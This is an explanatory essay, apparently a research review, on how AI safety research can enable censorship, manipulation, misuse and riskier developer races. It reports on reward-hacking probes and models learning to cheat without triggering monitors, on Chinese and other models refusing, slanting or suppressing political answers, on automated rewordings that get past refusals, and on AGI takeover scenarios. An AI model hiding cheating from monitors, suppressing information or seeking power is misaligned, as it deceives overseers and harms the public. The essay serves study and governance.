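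These benefits outweigh the documented downside of interpretability research so far, which is a modest contribution to more efficient architectures. Most of that efficiency gain would probably have happened anyway. The balance could change if companies start to train models on the signals their monitors use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that can detect a clear internal signal of cheating in real time across large numbers of agents. A developer could use those probes to catch a cheating agent, or to reward a model in training for not setting them off. The second use would be tempting because reward hacking makes products worse as well as less safe, but it could teach models to cheat without producing the signal that the monitor needs.

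Developers can also use the same knowledge less directly, to correct training data. In work that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described in September 2026, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a language model back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes, without giving up the broader gains in capability. Correcting the data is less likely to produce a model that evades the detector than rewarding the model for a clean reading, because the model is never trained on the detector's score. But if developers repeated the cycle often enough and kept only the versions that passed, they would still be selecting for models that the detector misses, so they would need at least one test that they did not use to choose between versions.

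## Alignment methods used for censorship, manipulation and private power

Tools for finding and removing unwanted behaviour in an AI system work for any developer, whatever behaviour that developer doesn't want. This leads to the bad principal problem, in which the party an AI system obeys wants to misuse it. The best evidence so far concerns chatbots' answers about politics, partly because governments and owners want to control these answers and partly because outsiders can test them by asking questions.

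All alignment makes a model withhold or change some answers, so a definition of misuse must identify which cases are wrongful. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which keeps information from users, from manipulation, which distorts it to somebody's advantage. They accept that societies disagree about where hate speech begins, and offer a deliberately strict test. Under this test, alignment is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors and harms users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. The human-rights part is easier to apply because nearly every state has formally accepted those rights. The second part depends on how much users know, so, read literally, it might not cover a change that the owner openly announces.

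Ball and Hackemann then divide a developer's control over a model into three stages and compare what someone would need to misuse it at each stage. The weights in the table are the model's parameters, and anyone who has them can retrain the model.

| | Filtering training data | Training on preferences or written rules | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
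| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### What the Chinese government requires

Chinese rules cover all three stages. Since August 2023 they have required AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must approve most generative models before release. Officials put batches of questions to the models, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

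The best-known figures come from unnamed sources in a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), citing that article, reports that companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

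The official minimums are much lower. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, specifies at least 2,000 test questions, 500 questions that the model must refuse and a library of 10,000 keywords. Both sets of figures may be right, since a company that fears rejection has reason to prepare far more than the minimum.

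The standard also requires at least 500 questions that a model must not refuse, which must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss China in acceptable terms rather than refuse all questions about it. This moves the requirement from censorship towards manipulation, as Ball and Hackemann use those words.

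Much of the standard would be familiar to any safety team. Its list of 31 risks includes discrimination, terrorism, pornography and breaches of privacy, but also subversion of state power and damage to the national image. It recommends regular tests for hidden backdoors and "safety fine-tuning", though the Chinese word translated as "safety" can also mean "security". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which are subject to the rules, were among the organisations that drafted them.

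Ball and Hackemann cite reports of governments outside China, including those of Vietnam, Russia and Iran, trying to develop or shape models to suit their politics. They also cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Filtering the training data

A model cannot repeat a fact that was left out of its initial training data, unless later training or the user supplies it. Filtering that data is therefore the most thorough form of control, but also the most expensive, because a developer who wants to change the filter has to train the model again from the beginning.

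Under the Chinese standard, developers must sample each source of data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also been developing a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets.

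Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model additional training on examples scripted by the Chinese state and asked it whether China was an autocracy. The original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 examples, it answered that China was a democracy and borrowed the Communist Party's own term for the system, "people's democracy".

The researchers could not retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8 per cent of the time. This is more likely to result from decades of censorship, which have shaped the Chinese text available to every developer, than from a choice by Anthropic, which had no evident reason to want it. If so, a government can influence models whose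 makers it has no power over.

Safety research made little difference at this stage, and censors mainly took its vocabulary. Developers already removed duplicates and adult pages from their data, sometimes by counting rude words, and the Chinese state was censoring the web long before anyone trained a language model on it. Better classifiers let a censor remove text that expresses a viewpoint as well as text that contains a name, but they improved mostly because language models became more capable.

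### Training on preferences or written rules

Safety research has contributed most to the next stage. A censor using RLHF can choose sympathetic raters and brief them carefully. With constitutional AI, the censor only has to edit the principles. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers, likewise only requires editing the policies. The censorship persists in every copy of the model, though further training can remove it and a cleverly worded request can get around it.

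The fullest comparison of finished models is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Some answers were worse than a refusal, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

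Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than censorship. General weakness or caution doesn't seem to explain the Chinese models' higher refusal rate, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Chinese training text doesn't seem to be the whole cause either, because switching to English didn't remove most of the difference. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 rules. Regulation could explain this, but ChatGLM was developed at a university and might have been more open anyway. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish a causal link.

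*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner design that changes only where a request is set. Its 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity are each set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The four main Chinese models tested refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in the invented country. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

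The refusals resemble censorship on Chinese social media, where earlier research found that censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed attempts to organise. The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people and 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 53.7 per cent of requests for help with a pro-government campaign. But they also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time when asked only to classify it, so lack of understanding does not explain these refusals.

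Liu and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this excess. Companies may train their models to refuse too much because the penalty for refusing too little is greater, safety training on other harms may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive, or the training text may be responsible. The American models refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, although their developers did not train them for Chinese approval. Some refusals about China therefore seem to arise without a censor's instructions, but the much larger effect in the Chinese models needs another cause.

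Comparing a model before and after this stage of training helps to locate that cause. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes such a test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but failed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such failure. This suggests that the later training caused the sensitivity, though the researchers do not say that Alibaba intended it.

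There is similar evidence from DeepSeek's models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports on 10,030 prompts that the reasoning model R1 censored. V3, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained base, censored only about 13 per cent of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the set includes only prompts that R1 censored, and V3 may censor others that R1 answers. Still, it suggests that much of R1's censorship came from training after the shared base. DeepSeek says it used constitutional AI to improve V3, the less censored of the two models. This is the best-documented Chinese use of the method, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek used it to censor.

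Safety research has mostly reduced the effort that censorship takes. A company that has a few thousand questions its model must decline can train the model on them by plain imitation, without RLHF or a constitution. But with methods that apply a rule across new situations, the company doesn't have to anticipate every question. Axios argued in 2024 that the time and computing power Chinese companies spent on political guardrails slowed their progress. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (December 2025) reported that some officials were reluctant to regulate too heavily, for fear of leaving China in second place. If controlling models makes them perform worse, a government has a reason to control them less. More efficient alignment methods weaken that reason, and this is probably the largest counterfactual effect that safety research has had on censorship.

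### Controls at the time of use

After training, a company can add a system prompt (instructions the model reads before each conversation) or a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs the service can change these within minutes. Neither changes the model itself, so the control disappears when someone else runs the model without them.

Filters of this kind are sometimes visible. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) looked for less obvious cases in DeepSeek's R1. The researchers took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored, asked R1 to comment on each in Chinese, and compared its written reasoning with its answer. Twelve topics (1.9 per cent)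 produced an error message or a blank. For another 72 (about 11 per cent), the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. Neither happened on any of 20 neutral topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

Counting words is a rough measure, since an answer can discuss a subject without using the counted words. But if the count is even roughly right, an audit of blocked requests alone would have missed most of the suppression. Qiu and colleagues could not determine whether R1 had learned to leave things out or DeepSeek applied a further step between the reasoning and the answer.

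CEIAS, a Central European research institute, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. It used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the question had nothing to do with China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Across the ten most affected topics, such insertions appeared in 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. Another AI model scored the answers, and providers may have added their own prompts, so the figures describe what OpenRouter's users would see and may not hold for the models themselves.

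Newer classifiers draw on AI safety research, unlike the keyword filters that Chinese companies spent years building for chat and social media. A probe that detects requests for weapons advice with a tiny fraction of the compute a language model uses could detect dissent just as efficiently if someone trained it on different examples.

The best-known case outside China involves a company owner rather than a government. Ball and Hackemann report that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his chatbot, Grok, on subjects including left-wing violence and non-binary gender. Grok's tone soon shifted. It also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann attribute those claims to a deliberate change made to suit Musk's politics. Musk's company, xAI, said at the time that someone had altered the system prompt without authorisation, but on either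 account a few lines of text changed what a widely used chatbot told the public.

The control was also clumsy. After an update with instructions to be more "politically incorrect", Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. More precise alignment would have spared Musk that embarrassment, but also made the political slant harder to notice.

Safety research contributed to this case indirectly. A system prompt can steer a model only because developers have trained the model to follow instructions, which was the purpose of InstructGPT. But customers wanted such models for ordinary reasons, and companies would have built them anyway. Musk's ownership mattered more than any particular method. His public promise also shows the weakness in the private-interest part of Ball and Hackemann's definition, since users could see that he meant to change the answers but had no say in it.

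### Misaligned or misused AGI

A bad principal could do much more with AGI than slant a chatbot's answers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a possible dilemma. If an AGI is misaligned and capable of overpowering humanity, it would have a reason to take control, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If it is aligned, it pursues the goals of whoever it answers to, and those people could use it to take control of everyone else. This kind of misuse seems to depend on successful alignment, because a long plan to seize power requires an AGI that reliably carries out each step.

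Critics doubt that a misaligned AGI would seize power. They argue that extreme power may serve a given goal little better than moderate power, and that an AGI might act on a collection of learned habits rather than consistently pursue one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that takeover would take little effort for a sufficiently superior system, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more power is nearly always useful. They add that a system acting on habits could also have learned to seek power. They claim only that the risk is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive experimental evidence.

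The other half of the dilemma has a simple defence from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued that a completely aligned AGI does by definition whatever its operators want, so alignment itself creates the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject this defence because the danger depends on whose goals the system follows. If it follows the goals of one group, that group can use it against outsiders, but there are no outsiders if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally.

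Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power for itself, yet still be too hard to control for anyone else to seize power with it. Partial alignment might also do little to prevent a takeover by the system, yet allow a single catastrophic act of misuse. Much depends on whether the system adapts when its principal's wishes change, as a would-be dictator would need it to. A system fixed on his old goals is less useful to him, but it may drift into misalignment with everyone.

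For these reasons Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the relation between alignment and misuse a tradeoff that depends on context. How much a technique adds to the risk of misuse depends on who can apply it, what access they have and what restrains them. They hope that the group a system serves might include everybody, but acknowledge that this gives little reassurance in practice, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

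Some researchers think several leading alignment techniques, including RLHF and constitutional AI, increase the risk that AI will be used for censorship, manipulation or private power. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" concedes that its methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Another such technique is representation engineering, which finds the pattern of activity in a network that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and can then strengthen or weaken it. Ordinary users can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internals, but designers can, and so can anyone who steals or downloads the weights.

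An AGI with its own goal of resisting misuse might be hard for a bad principal to exploit. But many safety researchers want AGI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct or redirect it, and such a system would also accept malicious corrections. Customers may also not want an assistant that resists them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name robustness research, the control of untrusted models (AI control) and governance as approaches that may avoid or reduce the tradeoff. Robustness research stabilises a system's behaviour without determining what that behaviour should be. Governance includes slowing a race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm.

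Robustness research only partly avoids these misuses. In a preliminary test by Liu and colleagues, using separate requests about authoritarian politics, an automated search for new wordings got answers to 74.5 per cent of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. This kind of weakness helps would-be autocrats get round safety rules, but it also helps citizens get round censors. Ball and Hackemann report a libertarian argument that such tricks safeguard freedom, like the private networks people use to evade internet censorship. Making models robust to these tricks would protect a good designer's system from bad users, but it would also remove that safeguard and make a bad designer's choices harder to undo.

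AI control has a similar limit, because it would let a malicious developer get useful work from a model they could not otherwise trust. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that control methods could draw on information about who uses AI and for what, which an authoritarian government would also want. Preventing misuse then depends mostly on governance, which they too consider essential. Governance can restrain a company or a criminal, but it helps least when the government itself is misusing AI.

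### Reasons to continue, and ways to limit the harm

Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. Ball and Hackemann cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment in chatbots, and the help criminals could get from models without safeguards. They expect the need for alignment to grow as AI acts with less supervision. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a technique may be worth using even if it always makes misuse more likely, depending on how much it changes each risk. In an invented example, alignment work cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of an equally bad misuse from 3 to 6 per cent. If the two outcomes cannot both happen, the total risk falls from 13 to 10 per cent. If the chance of misuse rose to 12 per cent instead, the total would be 16 per cent and the work would have done harm. Nobody can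 yet estimate the real figures with any confidence.

Alignment lets a government remove only the answers it dislikes from a model, whereas a ban deprives the country of a useful product. Some people think the worry about censorship is exaggerated, since governments can already ban models and courts in democracies protect free speech. But the courts may be little help against private owners. Ball and Hackemann note that the US constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship on a model but might protect a company that slants its own.

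They mainly propose auditing models and having many different ones, and also teaching people to recognise slanted answers. They want developers to disclose their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. Because a hostile state will not cooperate, they also call for standard tests that outsiders can run on any model. These tests should cover many countries and measure authoritarian tendencies as well as left or right leanings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that safety evaluations should routinely consider misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

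Auditors would need to count evasive answers as well as refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models gave evasive answers to 23 per cent of the political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English, often by directing the user to official channels. When the researchers counted only explicit refusals, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Including evasions widened the gap in Chinese, though it stayed smaller than in English. Published weights also help auditors, because researchers needed them to compare Qwen2.5 before and after its later training.

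When several models are available, users can compare answers and leave a model they distrust, much as readers can with newspapers. Open weights strengthen this remedy because outsiders can retrain a censored model, using the same methods that installed a political rule to remove it. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 trained to answer questions that the original avoided.

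But people in China, where the authorities block Western chatbots, have the least choice. Several models may also share a slant if they learned from the same censored text, as Claude's answers in Chinese suggest. Ball and Hackemann warn that variety could also shrink if companies that want access to the market of a country with strict rules apply those rules to everyone to avoid the cost of separate versions.

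Plurality is harder to defend for AGI than for chatbots, where a second system can supply what the first leaves out. A second AGI might limit what the first one's owner can do, but its own owner could misuse it too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that releasing the weights of powerful models gives more people the chance to misuse them, while withholding the weights concentrates power in a few hands.

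## How shared safety results change what competing developers do

A safety result can do harm even if no developer wants to misuse AI. It may lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back, or lead rivals to push one another to take greater risks. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied these reactions with simple mathematical models. The models help identify when publishing a safety result makes a disaster less likely, but they cannot predict what companies will do.

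### The dangerous valley

Suppose a developer has finished a system and must decide whether to deploy it. Deployment would earn the developer 10 (in billions of dollars, say), and the developer would bear 50 of the damage if the system caused a disaster. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 20 from deployment and lose 1,000 in a disaster. If p is the probability of disaster, the expected value of deployment is

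for the developer: 10 − 50p

for society: 20 − 1,000p

The developer gains from deployment if the risk is below 20 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 2 per cent. The dangerous valley is the range between those figures. The table shows how a safety result changes society's expected value, depending on the risk before and after.

| Risk before | Risk after | Deployed before? | Deployed after? | Change for society |
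|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | No | Yes | −80 |
| 15% | 10% | Yes | Yes | +50 |
| 30% | 1% | No | Yes | +10 |
| 15% | 1% | Yes | Yes | +140 |

A safety result that cuts the risk from 30 to 10 per cent leaves society worse off, because the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have held back. Cutting the risk from 15 to 10 per cent helps, because the developer would have deployed anyway. A result that brings the risk below 2 per cent helps whether the risk started at 30 or 15 per cent.

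A published safety method reaches developers in different positions at the same time. Suppose it halves the risk of three systems, from 30, 16 and 3 per cent. The developer of the riskiest system now deploys it at 15 per cent, a loss to society of 130 units. The other two developers had already deployed, so society gains 80 and 15 units from their lower risks. Society loses 35 units overall, even though all three systems became safer.

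Guest and colleagues call the developer's reaction risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. They add that a similar valley exists earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous even before release. Regulators and the public can also lead society into the valley if a modest safety improvement persuades them to drop their objections.

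The valley arises in this example because the developer receives half of society's gain but bears only a twentieth of the damage. If it had to bear 500 of the damage, it would deploy only when the risk was below 2 per cent, which is also the best threshold for society. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block a deployment, and a windfall clause, in which a developer commits in advance to share profits above some very high level. If the clause took 6 of the developer's 10, the developer would deploy only when the risk was below 8 per cent, so the result that cuts the risk from 30 to 10 per cent would no longer cause a harmful deployment. They also want developers to guard the weights of dangerous models, since a thief may accept risks that the original developer would not.

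Little evidence shows how often fear of disaster deters developers. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot despite the risks, so a published safety method would probably have made that launch safer without causing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), however, may have encouraged some releases. In both cases the companies mainly risked embarrassment, so the cases provide little evidence of how they would treat a system that could cause a catastrophe.

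### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition gives a developer another reason to take risks, because a rival may win while it waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this pressure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
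| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, assigned at random | 0 to µ |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 to 1 |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 to 1 |
| µ | The importance of capability compared with skimping on safety | Above 0 |

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

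The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

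s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
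| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 45.2% |

Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer in all these examples. Information about teams' capabilities usually makes it more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

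The finding about information also depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which luck also affects who wins. In that model, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that know they are far apart have less reason to cut corners. The race becomes more dangerous if the losers' systems can also cause disasters, partly because teams that are behind skimp most on safety and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions.

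The last row of the table shows what would happen if a published method halved the speed that every team must give up for each step of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, explains that a higher µ means a smaller sacrifice of speed for a given level of safety. Halving that sacrifice has the same effect as doubling µ from 2 to 4. With five bitter rivals, the risk falls from 60–67 per cent to 20–45 per cent, because each team gains less by skimping on safety.

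Another kind of safety result would leave the disaster just as likely. Suppose a method adds the same bonus to every team's score, whatever its level of safety. Each team could use the bonus to become safer without becoming slower, but the teams stay in the same order, so each still gains as much as before by skimping on safety. The teams therefore choose the same safety levels, and the whole benefit goes into performance.

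Sharing can also make the race more dangerous in this model. If teams publish results that narrow the range of their capabilities, the effect is the same as lowering µ.

### When a breakthrough leaves risk unchanged

The political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues used their safety-performance tradeoff model to study how the benefit of shared safety research can disappear. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle in which safety researchers discover how to align many AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance and tell every relevant company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

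In the model, a firm's performance determines its chance of beating its rivals, and its safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. At any given level of safety knowledge, a firm that wants more performance must accept more risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) used a similar model in which firms divide their spending between performance and safety, and computed the choices that no firm would want to change on its own.

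A much simplified version shows how the benefit can vanish. Two firms have performance levels P₁ and P₂, and K stands for the safety knowledge they share:

chance that firm 1 wins = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂)

risk from a firm's system = 0.2% × P / K

Suppose K is 1 and both firms have settled at a performance of 50, so each system carries a 10 per cent risk. A published breakthrough then doubles K. If the firms stayed at 50, the risk would fall to 5 per cent. But the contest is now the same as before with every performance figure doubled, so the incentives that led both firms to 50 now lead them to 100, where the risk is 10 per cent again. Each firm still has an even chance of winning, and the systems are more powerful but no safer.

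The benefit is lost completely only if firms can easily increase performance. If no firm could get beyond 70, both would stop there and the risk would be 7 per cent. If both had already reached their performance limit before the breakthrough, they could not use any of the benefit to increase performance, and the risk would fall by half. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety are more likely to be at this limit already, so their risks may fall most when someone publishes a safety method. More careful companies have held back some performance and may respond to a small safety gain by increasing it.

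A safety improvement can even increase total risk in the model, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rivalry between states, also found that a safety improvement can backfire by leading a state to deploy a more dangerous version of a technology. Once the technology is safe enough, every further improvement reduces the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version.

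### Conditions under which sharing helps

Sharing is most likely to reduce risk if developers would take the dangerous step anyway, whether because they care little about safety or because they fear losing the race. It also helps if the result is strong enough to move a system past the range in which added safety raises overall risk, or if it makes further safety easier to achieve without doing the same for performance. A deception-detection method that slightly slows a model may meet the last condition, but a method that makes models both more obedient and more useful, as RLHF did, is less likely to.

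Jensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about computing power, which firms can use to improve safety or performance. When similar firms compete, cheaper computing makes them safer if safety improves faster than performance as spending grows, and less safe if performance improves faster. The same reasoning applies to any published method that helps with both.

The effect also depends on whether the shared results help a lagging developer catch up. That makes the race closer, which is usually more dangerous. But Stafford and colleagues found an exception for bitter enemies when the laggard is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners. If that laggard catches up, the shared risk falls. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence that laggards cut corners. Participants who were behind were more likely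 to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, so one player's recklessness could spread to the other.

### More firms, more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The number of competitors has a large effect in the model. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

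The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm can rationally do this if it expects a rival to build AGI anyway, since staying out would not remove the danger. In markets below the critical size, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

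Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not model the publication of safety research, but their results suggest two ways it could affect risk. A published method resembles a grant of resources to every firm, because each can reach its old level of safety with fewer resources and use the rest as it likes. Risk could therefore rise or fall. Publication could also bring in new competitors that could not have developed a safe enough product alone, and in this model the resulting fragmentation would increase risk.

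### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

These models mostly treat rivals as making a single choice, but real companies can watch one another and respond. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two profit-seeking firms could slow development in this way without a government forcing them to.

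In their model, each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. Safety advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. In the simplest case, it strikes at a constant rate λ. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

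Two thresholds determine what the firms can sustain if they start level with each other and with safety:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a safe pace and race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is sustainable and an unconditional race is not.

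Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. The thresholds are then 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.7, the firms can keep to a safe pace as long as each expects the other to do so. Now suppose a published safety result makes it less dangerous to be ahead of safety, for example by containing most failures, and λ falls to 0.4. Each firm would then gain by racing, so they can no longer sustain a safe pace. They go from facing no risk to facing a danger that will eventually harm them if they keep racing.

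A safety result that leaves λ at 0.7 but speeds up safety progress from 0.5 to 0.8 has the opposite effect. The thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The firms can still sustain a safe pace, but they can't sustain racing regardless of what the other does, because each now gives up so little by waiting for safety. Faster progress on making advanced systems safe is therefore more useful to firms that want to cooperate than a way to make unsafe systems slightly less deadly.

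Fudenberg and Koh also found that a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal systems until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but in their model teams choose their safety levels once and cannot punish a rival for racing. When firms can respond to each other, openness about capabilities lets each check that the other is not racing.

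Each company also has to trust the other to respond sensibly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to make. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar choice in which stopping is permanent. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster, even when each would stop if it were sure the other would too. Sharing a safety technique does not remove that suspicion, but publishing information about capabilities and plans might.

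### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Besides safety methods, developers can share source code, scientific results, data, capabilities and goals. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers whether they should. Like OpenAI's founders, Bostrom expected openness to make a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, but he thought it could also make disaster more likely.

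He expected openness about basic research to speed up AI somewhat, leaving less time to prepare. Safety research was already fairly open, so a general increase in openness would probably help capabilities research more. But he considered this effect modest and worried more that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

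In a close race, the leader can't pause without losing its lead. If designing, installing and testing the controls takes another six months after an advanced system works, a developer with a year's lead can do it, but one with a three-month lead will fall behind if it tries. A close race also rules out using a safe but inefficient system. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead while looking for something better. When many developers are close to the front, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

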